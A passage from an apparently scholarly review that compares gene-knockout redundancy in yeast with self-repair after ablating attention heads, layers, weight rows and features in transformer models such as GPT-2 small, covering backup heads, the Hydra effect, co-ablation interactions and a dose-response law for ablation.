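Most of these assignments are inferences. The survivors included 47 knockouts of genes without a paralog. These must have used a detour if the reaction really was active, and flux data confirmed this for ten of them. Another 24 knockouts with flux data were of genes with both a paralog and a possible detour. Fluxes changed in four of these but not in the other 20, where the paralog had evidently taken over the same reaction. For 114 more genes, the cell could not live without the reaction according to the model, yet each single knockout survived. A paralog is the natural explanation, provided that the model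 hasn't missed a detour.

The measured cases include some of the clearest evidence that a network can compensate for a missing gene. Deleting *ZWF1* blocks one branch of a pathway that supplies building blocks and NADPH, which cells use to build other molecules. The mutant made the building blocks by running another branch backward, and it increased the flux through another enzyme that makes NADPH.

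That mutant still grew noticeably worse than normal yeast in minimal medium. Blank and colleagues scored survival by growth on plates, which they left for up to a week so that slow strains would show. Some survivors were plainly sick; the strain without *FUM1*, for example, took up glucose at about half the normal rate. The 75% and 25% shares therefore apply to why cells survive a deletion, not to why a deletion has no effect.

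The 75% for paralogs is much higher than the 15–28% from Papp and colleagues, mainly because Blank's team left out the idle genes before dividing up the rest. Adding back the roughly 302 idle genes (45% of 672) to the 227 dispensable genes the team did divide up gives 529. Idle reactions then account for 57% of dispensable genes, paralogs for 32% and alternative pathways for 11%. The paralog figure is just above Papp's range, and the other two fall inside theirs. The agreement is encouraging, though both groups relied on models of yeast metabolism and could share the same mistakes.

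### The Utrecht study

Amini, Holstege and Kemmeren (2017), in *Growth condition dependency is the major cause of non-responsiveness upon genetic perturbation*, looked beyond metabolism and used a more sensitive test than growth. They say that about 66% of yeast deletions have little or no detectable effect on growth in one rich medium. Using measurements of gene activity in 1,484 deletion strains, they called a strain non-responsive if no more than three other genes changed activity significantly, by a factor of more than 1.7. By this standard, 784 strains (53%) were non-responsive.

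They then looked for genes whose loss another gene could fully compensate for. If two paralogs can completely replace each other, losing either one should be harmless under any conditions. The team therefore required both deletion strains in a pair to be non-responsive, and used Hillenmeyer's growth data to check that each grew poorly in no more than 5% of 278 conditions. Of the 784 genes, 133 (17%) met both criteria. To estimate the error rate, the team counted the paralog pairs that passed the growth test even though both deletions had altered gene activity, since such pairs cannot fully replace each other. From that count, they estimated that about 10% of the 133 were errors.

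For unrelated genes, the team required a negative interaction between the two and low sensitivity to conditions. Those criteria alone would have given an error rate of about 70%, so the team also excluded pairs with more than about 40 negative interactions with other genes. This left 97 genes (12%), which the team describes as having "pathway-based redundancy." That uses "redundancy" loosely, since the partners need not do the same job, and the team doubts whether all of them should count as redundant. The pair Kar5 and Prm3, for example, both help cell nuclei fuse during mating. Cells that are only growing don't do this, so the pair could equally be classed with the genes that matter only under other conditions.

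The team attributed the remaining 554 genes (71%) to dependence on conditions. They did this by elimination, so a gene could be included without ever having shown a defect under any condition. Non-responsive strains had fewer defects across Hillenmeyer's conditions than responsive ones did. Amini and colleagues take this as a sign that the genes have specialized roles, which is possible, but it doesn't show that the genes matter under other conditions.

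The method probably makes the remainder too large, for two reasons. First, the team deliberately left out partial backup, so a gene whose paralog covers for it in rich medium but not in some other medium counts as condition-dependent. Second, only 205 of the 1,298 close paralog pairs on the team's list had both members among the strains with gene-activity data, and a gene whose only backup was missing from the data went into the remainder by default.

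Most of the non-responsive genes are active in normal cells, even though the cells don't need the proteins they make. One possible explanation the team considered is that cells keep most parts of a protein complex available and make a key part only when the complex is needed. For example, the GID complex breaks down an enzyme when yeast switches to glucose, and one of its parts, Vid24, is undetectable until glucose arrives. But this explains only some cases and leaves most unexplained, because the team found a strongly regulated part in only 18 of 127 complexes that contain condition-dependent genes (14%), the same rate as among yeast complexes in general.

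### Why the figures differ

| Study | Knockouts divided among the causes | Not needed in the condition tested | Paralogs | Other pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Deletions with no phenotype, nearly all genes | not separated | 23–59% | not separated |
| Hannay and colleagues, by the formula above | Survivable deletions, 4,366 genes | not separated | at least 5% | not separated |
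| Papp and colleagues | Dispensable metabolic genes | 37–68% | 15–28% | 4–17% |
| Blank and colleagues | Survivable deletions in active reactions | left out | about 75% | about 25% |
| Blank and colleagues, with idle genes put back | All dispensable metabolic genes | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Amini and colleagues | 784 non-responsive strains | 71% | 17% | 12% |

None of the studies has a category for how the cell responds to losing a gene. This omission probably matters little in yeast, because transcriptional adaptation is unlikely in the deletion strains, and the paralog category already includes paralogs that increase their output in response.

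Much of the spread in these estimates comes from which genes are counted in the denominator. Leaving out idle genes more than doubled the share that Blank and colleagues attributed to paralogs. Counting every deletion that yeast survives as harmless, as in Hannay's data, cuts the lower limit for paralogs to about a fifth of Gu's lower limit. Estimates of how many deletions have no effect also differ. Plech and colleagues put the figure at 40% of yeast genes, while the 2002 barcode experiment implied 69%. In a genome of 6,000 genes, that gap is more than 1,700 genes, and deleting many of them presumably has small effects that only the better tests detect.

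The categories also overlap. *CAN1* compensates for the loss of *CPA1*, but only when the medium contains arginine. A study that requires backup to work in every condition would assign *CPA1* to conditions, while one that looked only at rich medium would assign it to backup. The Utrecht method assigns every such gene to conditions, so its 71% for conditions is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate, and its 29% for backup is closer to a lower limit. For the same reason, backup could still be common in rich medium even though 97% of deletions slow growth in at least one condition.

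Nobody has established how many genes in the Utrecht remainder matter in some natural condition, or how many have a partial backup that the method ignored. Outside metabolism, no equivalent of a flux measurement can show whether a missing gene's process was running in the first place. For metabolic genes, the ranking is fairly secure. Idle reactions account for the most knockouts without a phenotype, followed by paralogs and then, far behind, detours. The same ranking is plausible for other genes, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one study's remainder.

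### Whether one gene at a time is the right unit

In February 2026 Tautz and colleagues called the lack of clear phenotypes in so many knockouts a "largely unresolved challenge." They accept that geneticists usually find more functions when they test more natural conditions, but object that people have often used untested conditions to explain the problem away. That objection has some force against any category made up of the cases left over after other explanations are counted.

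They argue more broadly that most traits are polygenic, meaning they depend on many genes with small effects. Their main example is human height. A study of 5.4 million people linked it to more than 12,000 DNA variants, spread over regions that make up 21% of the genome. According to one theory they discuss, practically every gene that varies between people and is active in the relevant tissue contributes a little to a trait like this. On that view, a knockout with no visible effect may need no special explanation. If 1,000 genes contributed equally to a yeast cell's growth and their effects added up, losing one would slow growth by 0.1%. Hardly any laboratory would detect the change, even though no other gene had compensated for the loss.

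Height is weak evidence about knockouts, because most height variants change a gene's activity only slightly, and a gene whose small variations have tiny effects can still have a huge effect when it is gone. Small additive effects also can't explain yeast's many synthetic lethal pairs, since losing two genes in the example would slow growth by only 0.2%. Tautz and colleagues claim only that a polygenic account better explains some apparent cases of redundancy, which is reasonable.

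They argue more convincingly that a knockout's effect isn't a fixed property of the gene. They cite a study of the same mutation in 30 laboratory strains of mice, which found that different strains could support opposite conclusions about the gene's function. The two yeast strains with different essential genes, described earlier, are another example. The percentages in the table come from a few laboratory strains and might well differ in another.

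Tautz and colleagues would rather study many genes at once. They propose, for example, starting many populations from the same stock, selecting all of them for the same trait, and tracking both the trait and the whole genome over the generations. If the populations reached the same result through different sets of genes, it would show that many combinations can produce the trait, which no collection of single knockouts can reveal. Such experiments are hard to do because even one may require measuring and sequencing more than 10,000 individuals.

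## Neural networks that keep working after a part is removed

Testing many genes at once is slow and expensive, but in an artificial neural network, a researcher can switch off any combination of parts in seconds, read the exact state of every other part, and then restore the original. The network's connections stay fixed during the test, so new mutations can't explain a recovery as they can in yeast. Yet researchers face the same puzzle as geneticists, because a network often performs almost as well after losing a part that seemed to perform the task.

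### The parts of a transformer

Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The list works as a running sum. Each component takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it.

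The components are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the running sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If one token's logit is $m$ higher than another's, the network gives the first token $e^m$ times the probability of the second. A difference of 2.57 therefore means odds of about 13 to 1.

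Removing a component has a direct effect, because its contribution to the sum disappears. It can also have indirect effects, because later components receive a different input and may change what they add. Self-repair occurs when those changes offset part of the damage.

### Three ways to remove a component

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the usual average. Suppose one number in a head's output always lies between 9 and 11. Only the variation carries information, but setting the number to zero also takes about 10 away from the sum that later components read, and that shift may cause most of the harm.

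Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs, here 10. This removes what varies across those inputs and keeps what they share, so the result depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls mean ablation the conservative choice.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with one it produced on a different input, perhaps 9.4. The value is realistic but carries the wrong information. Single replacements give noisy results, so researchers average over several. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used replacements from 15 other prompts.

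### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang's team studied how it completes sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of their names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off at "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. The team measured performance by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the right one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

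The researchers traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that John has appeared twice, and others use that information to make later heads attend less to John. Three "name movers" then copy the remaining name to the output. To check that name movers copy names in general, the team calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

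When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads that directly affected the answer and found that others had taken over. They named eight of these heads backup name movers. The number is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how large an effect a head needed to be counted.

The eight heads differ from one another. Four behave much like the name movers, two give equal attention to both names, and two concentrate on John. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and heads may look redundant only because researchers have studied a small part of what the model does. Many yeast paralogs likewise look redundant when researchers study only a small part of what the cell does.

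Some of the recovery came instead from two heads that lower the logit of the right name in the intact model. After the ablation, one lowered it less and the other began to raise it.

Feed-forward layers showed a similar pattern. The model still did well when the team ablated any single one except the first, but it could not do the task when the team ablated all the later ones together.

Backups also make it hard to know whether an account of a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough on its own. An account that includes only one of them reproduces the model's normal behavior perfectly. But if a researcher ablates that circuit, the model keeps working when the account implies that it should fail. The team therefore removed the same heads from its 26-head circuit and from the whole model and compared the results.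 They agreed closely for most choices of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so even the circuit with backups was incomplete.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath's team looked for compensation in a much larger, 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They ablated whole attention or feed-forward layers and compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what a layer itself adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers recalculate.

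For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because damage to one layer could spread to others. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss. If a middle layer added 2 to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute more, while other attention layers hardly changed. The team named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the logit of the leading token, and lower it less when the attention layers have raised it less. This second response became more important with depth. When the team ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all the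 compensation came from feed-forward layers suppressing the logit less, rather than from other layers taking over the missing layer's work. Similarly, losing *RPL22* in human cells lifts a restraint on its paralog, which then increases.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show that an ablation can have no effect for two opposite reasons. The output is $y=x+f$, where $x$ is the part to be ablated and $f$ is a later part that responds to it. If $f$ supplies whatever $x$ fails to supply, it replaces the missing part and the output stays at its normal value. If $f=-x$, the output is always zero, so ablating $x$ removes a contribution that never reached the output.

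Wang's team had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns to work without them. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so compensation must have another possible cause. As with the evolution of backup genes, it is unclear why compensation would develop, since the network's parts are not ablated in normal use. McGrath's team conjectures that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that tolerate the loss, but nobody had tested this when they wrote. Another possibility is that heads overlap on one task because each is useful for other text, which would make the tolerance a by-product.

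### Removing the name movers and their backups together

Geneticists test for buffering by deleting both genes. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues applied this test to the name-choosing circuit, using zero ablation and a single sentence pattern on which the normal margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single-head losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
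| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the losses roughly add up. Removing both groups does almost twice as much damage as the sum of the single losses, while removing a random set of 11 heads causes no such excess. Because logits are logarithms of odds, adding losses in the margin is the same as multiplying the factors by which the odds fall, so the additive prediction resembles the product rule that yeast geneticists use. By that standard, the name movers and backups have a clear negative interaction.

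With all 11 heads removed, the model still picks the right name in 71% of the sentences, and the margin is still 1.27, or odds of about 3.6 to 1. Other components must still contribute to this margin, so the interaction falls well short of synthetic lethality.

Gong's team also measured what each group of heads adds directly to the margin. In the intact model, the name movers added 2.52, the backups added 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtracted 0.77. After the team removed the name movers, the backups added 1.68 and the other heads added 0.39. The backups' contribution therefore rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.16, so about half of the compensation came from heads outside the documented backup group.

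To test whether the backups' response matters, the team removed the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their normal values. The margin fell by a further 0.57. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) nevertheless disputes that backups switch on, and argues that the ablation reveals a coupling that already operates in the intact model.

### Finding a backup that looks idle

Gong's team designed a method to find backup heads without knowing in advance which heads they were. It measures each head's importance before and after removing a chosen set of primary heads, here the three name movers, and ranks the heads by how much their importance increases.

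To measure the effect of removing a head, let $\Delta_i$ be the resulting change in the logit of token $i$, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the intact model gives that token. The size of the effect is

$$E(\Delta)=\sum_i p_i(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)^2,$$

averaged over the prompts, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change weighted by $p_i$. Subtracting $\bar\Delta$ matters because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. The score of head $u$ is then

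$$E(\Delta_{u\mid S})-E(\Delta_u),$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the effect of removing $u$ from the intact model and $\Delta_{u\mid S}$ is its effect once the primary set $S$ is gone. A head whose effect rises from 0.01 to 0.08 scores 0.07. One with an effect of 0.50 both times scores zero, however important it is.

The team proved that measuring each head only in the intact model can fail completely. In their example, the output is

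$$q+(1-q)b,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if not, and $b$ is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if not. A third head, $n$, is just as active as the backup but doesn't affect the output.

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Backup alone | 1 |
| Irrelevant head alone | 1 |
| Primary heads | 1 |
| Primary heads and irrelevant head | 1 |
| Primary heads and backup | 0 |

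While the primary heads are present, $q=1$ and the output is 1 whatever the value of $b$, so removing the backup or slightly changing its activity has no effect. The backup and the irrelevant head therefore have the same activity, sensitivity to small changes and single-ablation effect, and no score that uses only these three properties can distinguish them. A single-knockout screen would miss two interchangeable genes for the same reason.

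Real backups are not completely idle, so the team tested how well different scores could pick out the eight documented ones from the 141 heads left after excluding the name movers. The conditional score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the best standard score from the intact model, which estimates each head's importance from gradients, the figure was 66.5%, and for single ablation it was 60.3%. The conditional score did slightly better with mean or resample ablation. However, only four of its top eight heads were documented backups.

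Removing any three heads might disturb the model enough to make the same eight heads look important. To test this, Gong's team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, overall change in the output, and depth in the network. When the team used these as the primary set, the score fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

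The main test is somewhat circular, since Wang's team had identified the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong's team therefore built a second reference set using only the intact model. It contained five heads that attended to the right name and copied names but contributed little to the answer. Three of them were documented backups. The conditional score did even better on this set (98.3%), while single ablation did worse than chance (44.4%).

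The second set also shows that some measurements of the intact model can reveal a likely backup. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with the name movers' activity identified the documented backups almost as well as the conditional score did (93%). The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only facts about individual heads. Geneticists can likewise suspect a backup when two paralogs resemble each other. Resemblance is an imperfect guide in both cases. Removing the eight heads with the most similar activity, along with the name movers, reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than removing the conditional score's top eight did.

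The evidence from other circuits and models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested whether the conditional score predicted which heads compensated for the damage in 12 further experiments on GPT-2 small. The relationship was positive in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed four heads that help to continue repeated sequences, along with ten more heads chosen by the score. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7. But the gradient-based score, which doesn't use the damaged model, did about as well, with a factor of 6.9. The conditional score's advantage is therefore clear only in the one circuit where researchers had already documented the backups.

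### Two small losses with a large joint effect

A more extreme case comes from DNABERT-2, a transformer that fills in hidden pieces of DNA sequence. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) removed single rows from the weight tables that feed-forward layers use to write to the running sum. Each row controls one number in the sum. The team measured the model's loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer.

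Removing one row from layer 9 raised the loss by 0.022, and removing another row from the same layer raised it by 0.006, so a researcher who tested one row at a time would have dismissed both. Removing both together raised the loss by 2.04, about 72 times the sum of the two separate increases. On a typical hidden piece, a rise of 0.022 lowers the probability of the right answer by about 2%, while a rise of 2.04 cuts it to about an eighth of its former value.

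The team also measured many combinations drawn from ten rows, including these two. A statistical model that allowed for interactions between pairs explained 79% of the variation in the results of unseen combinations, compared with 58% for a model that only added up single effects. Of the 45 pairs, these two rows had the largest estimated interaction, even though the team had left the direct test of the pair out of the data.

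The results could mean that each row is the other's backup, but they also fit a threshold, where the model tolerates a moderate disturbance from any source and fails beyond some limit. When the team halved both rows instead of removing them, the interaction was only 0.053, compared with 2.01 for full removal. If the interaction had grown in proportion to the product of the two reductions, full removal would have made it four times as large, not 38 times. If there is a threshold, the two rows resemble the worm proteins GAP-1 and SLI-1, neither of which does the other's job.

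The same team found a stranger pattern in one layer of a language model, SmolLM2-1.7B.

| Rows removed | Sum of the single increases in loss | Increase when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986% | 867% |
| 227 and 749 | 701% | 773% |
| 161 and 749 | 289% | 2% |

Removing row 161 alone raises the loss by 287%, and removing row 749 alone raises it by 2%. Removing both raises it by only 2%. Removing row 161 therefore does serious damage only while row 749 is present, an interaction that removing row 749 alone does not reveal. Such a cancellation could easily come from a programming error, so the team repeated the measurements with independently written code and got the same values. They do not propose a mechanism.

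Tzanakakis and colleagues describe both findings as proofs that such interactions exist in one model. They do not estimate how common they are.

### When the joint effect is smaller than the sum

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, March 2026) reported the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov removed features instead of heads or rows. A feature is a direction in the running sum that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. Many features correspond to known biological processes.

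A companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), gives the procedure for ablating one feature. The researcher uses the autoencoder to express the running sum as features, sets the chosen feature to zero, and converts the result back. The researcher then adds to the running sum only the change caused by zeroing the feature, so the autoencoder's errors don't count as part of the ablation. The later layers then run as usual.

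Kendiukhov tested eight sets of three features, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. Most sets came from a single biological process. For each feature in layer 17, the study measured the change $d$ in standard deviations and calculated

$$R=\frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A|+|d_B|+|d_C|}.$$

$R$ averaged 0.59 for sets from a single process, and the typical ratio for pairs of features was 0.74. Of 5,000 measurements, 94% showed a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and only seven measurements showed a larger one.

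Kendiukhov calls this massive redundancy and suggests that each feature carries a redundant copy of the same information. But if one feature could stand in for another, removing either alone would do little and removing both would do a lot, giving a ratio above 1. An invented pair of parts that together contribute 10 units to an output shows the difference:

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Joint loss ÷ sum |
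|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 | above any limit |
| Each part adds half | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Both are steps in one chain | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

The name movers and their backups have a ratio of 1.9, as expected of parts that can replace each other. The Geneformer features behave more like steps in a chain. A chain is plausible because a feature in layer 0 can influence one in layer 5, which can influence one in layer 11. If removing the first feature already weakens the other two, removing those as well adds little. A pure chain of three would give a ratio of one-third, so the features would have to be partly in series and partly independent.

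Overlap between pairs of features is enough to explain the fall from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triplets, which Kendiukhov describes as deepening redundancy. If every pair had a ratio of 0.74 and the overlaps added up, the ratio for all three would be even lower, at 0.48.

The formula also lowers the ratio because it adds the sizes of the single effects and ignores their directions. If removing A raises a later feature by 1, removing B lowers it by 0.5, and the two effects add, the joint effect is 0.5. The sum of the sizes is 1.5, so the ratio is one-third even though A and B don't interact. Without the directions of the single effects, we can't tell how much of the reported pattern arises this way.

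Other work uses "redundancy" in the same way as Kendiukhov. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, also applies the word to joint effects that are smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and the redundancy measure of Tononi, Sporns and Edelman follows the same convention. Parts that are redundant in this sense have overlapping effects, but that doesn't necessarily mean the system can keep working without one of them.

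Other papers use "redundancy" to mean that one part can substitute for another. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analyzes pairs of heads in GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit. It reports the strongest redundancy between two kinds of head that both detect the repeated name, and describes them as a substitutable path. It reports the strongest "synergy" between one of those kinds and the heads that act next in the circuit, which steer attention away from the repeated name.

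Two parts in the same layer cannot form a chain, because neither receives the other's output, so testing features from a single layer would help to explain the Geneformer result. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes such a test for attention heads in a model that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Removing two similar first-layer heads together lowered the model's margin by 0.73, while the drops from removing each one alone added up to 2.24. For at least one head, the drop from removing it alone must therefore be 1.12 or more, which is larger than the drop from removing both. Neither a backup nor a chain would produce this result, although the paper calls the pair redundant. The pair looks more like rows 161 and 749 in SmolLM2, where losing one part is harmful only if the other remains.

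## Whether compensation in neural networks is triggered by the damage

When researchers remove the name movers from GPT-2 small, later heads add more to the right answer. This compensation could be triggered, meaning that a later component switches on when an earlier one fails. It could also be standing, meaning that a later component was already opposing the earlier one's signal and has less to oppose once that signal is gone.

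A single ablation cannot distinguish a backup triggered by the damage from a later component that always cancels part of an earlier one's effect. Suppose an early component adds 2 to the margin for the right answer, and a later one always cancels a quarter of that, or 0.5. Removing the early component takes away the 2 but also ends the cancellation, so the margin falls by only 1.5. The margin would also fall by 1.5 if a backup that normally does nothing added 0.5 when the early component stopped. If the early component's output is halved instead, the margin falls by 0.75 if the later component always cancels a quarter, but by 1 if the backup switches on only after heavier damage.

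### Copy suppression and rescaling

Part of the recovery in the name task comes from the two heads that normally lower the right name's logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what one of them, head 7 in layer 10, does in ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers its logit, which helps the model choose "war". When the team removed everything the head does except this suppression, about 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

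In the name task, the head suppresses the right name as it does other copied words. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of that name, so the head subtracts less. This is standing compensation, and the two suppressing heads together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads work differently. The name movers' output normally makes them attend less to the name, so without it they attend more and copy the name themselves. This restraint also existed before the name movers were removed, even though its loss looks like a backup switching on.

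In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating one head at a time in several families of models. Like McGrath's team, they compared direct effects with total effects. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from word to word. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the ablation improved the prediction. They thought it unlikely that a single clear mechanism explained the repair.

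Some of the repair requires no other head or layer to respond. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running sum by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Let $S$ be the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, $L$ the right word's logit, and $d$ the head's direct contribution. If the replacement output contributes nothing, the logit changes by

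$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)L-\frac{S}{S'}\,d.$$

With $L=15$, $d=0.5$ and a divisor ratio of 1.02, the change is $0.30-0.51=-0.21$, so a 2% change in scale repairs more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to this rescaling. McGrath's team had also seen reduced suppression by feed-forward layers, which Rushing and Nanda traced to small sets of neurons that vary from prompt to prompt.

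### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu varied the damage in steps. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin for the right answer.

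Let $a$ be a core neuron's activity on a statement, $a'$ its activity on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. The team set the neuron's activity to

$$a(\lambda)=m+\lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it would have on the partner.

Every ordinary ablation also corresponds to some dose. If a core neuron's activity is 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the midpoint is 5. Replacing the activity with an average of 5 gives a dose of 0, as intended. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −1.67, so the model receives a stronger "false" signal than the false statement produces. Researchers who use zero ablation may think they have removed the signal when they have reversed it.

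At each dose, the team measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer. They replaced its activity with the value it would have on the partner statement, whose core neuron they had set to the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. The proposed law is

$$E(\lambda)=b+\gamma\lambda.$$

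Here $b$ is the component's contribution when the core carries no information about the answer, and the slope $\gamma$ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. Components with a negative slope are "counterweights," which work against the core, and those with a positive slope are "relays," which pass its signal on.

For one neuron in the last layer of the Mistral model, $b=-0.39$ and $\gamma=-0.40$. The measured values below are averages over true and false statements.

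| Dose | Contribution by the law | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| −1 (reversed) | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| −3 | +0.81 | +1.16 |
| −5 | +1.61 | +1.62 |
| −7 | +2.41 | +1.59 |

At a dose of 0, the law gives −0.39. Neutralizing the core therefore appears to make this neuron restore 0.40 of the margin, although the neuron has followed the same law throughout.

The team fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at ½ and −½. The lines missed the new measurements by a median of 9% of each component's range and explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. For the Mistral neuron, the law predicts −0.59 and −0.19, and the measurements differed from these predictions by at most about 2% of the neuron's range.

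Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Slopes tended to be larger where a component's input weights lined up with the core's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This supports the idea that the coupling existed before any ablation, though the same alignment predicts a component's effect in the intact model about equally well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons the team checked. This doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure, because deleting a head usually shrinks the running sum, but swapping a neuron's value may not.

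The team repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small's name task by changing two of the name movers. Of the ten heads in later layers of the documented circuit, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The copy-suppressing head had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

### How far the law holds

The figure of 68 out of 81 is weaker evidence than it seems because it counts reliable slopes, and a component that switched on halfway through the range could also have one. The measurements at half doses are a better test, and they make a sharp switch unlikely for most of the components. They don't establish that the responses are straight lines. A curve with one extra term predicted the same measurements with about a sixth of the squared error, and almost any smooth response looks nearly straight over a short enough range.

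The team claims the law only for the short range of doses between −1 and 1. In the table, the Mistral neuron responds more strongly than the law predicts at −3 and more weakly at −7. Another neuron in the same layer behaves more like a switch. Its contribution rose by 0.46 as the dose fell from 1 to −1, then by about 1.77 as it fell from −1 to −3, nearly four times as fast. Its fitted line predicted the half doses no better than a constant would. Doses beyond −1 push the core past the values that either statement produces, so the steep rise may not occur in normal use, but it could occur in ordinary ablations. In GPT-2 small, replacing a name mover's output with its average gave a dose outside −1 to 1 for 40% of the sentence pairs with one head and 8% with the other.

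The choice of task and components also limits how far the result generalizes. The models gave one-word verdicts, and the researchers used only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly. They selected components whose output raises or lowers the scores of words such as "true", "false" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about components in general.

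Three heads in GPT-2 small did not fit the pattern. Two, both documented backups, barely responded even at a dose of −7. The response of the third, the other suppressing head, fell and then rose. When the team also controlled the main copy-suppressing head, the third head's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled, apparently because the main head had been absorbing much of the change. This explanation is plausible, but the team looked for it only after the third head had failed to fit.

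*Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that a component with almost no influence in the intact model could still switch on after an ablation. The backups that Gong and colleagues recruited by removing the name movers do not contradict the law, though they may seem to be such components. In Gong's example of a perfectly hidden backup, removing the backup has an effect of $1-q$, where $q$ is the strength of the primary heads. If $q$ can take intermediate values, this effect rises linearly from 0 when the primary heads are at full strength to 1 when they are gone. The backup looks idle in the intact network only because the primary heads are at full strength there.

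Real backups mostly behave similarly. Five of the seven documented backup heads that the dose experiment could reach followed the law. Gong's team showed that the backups matter more after the name movers are removed, and the dose experiment suggests that for most of them this increase is gradual. These findings are compatible, because a component's contribution can change while the rule that produces it stays fixed. The comparison is incomplete, since Gong's team removed three name movers and the dose experiment changed only two. Weakening all three in steps would show whether any backup in this circuit has a threshold.

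### How much of the repair is released suppression

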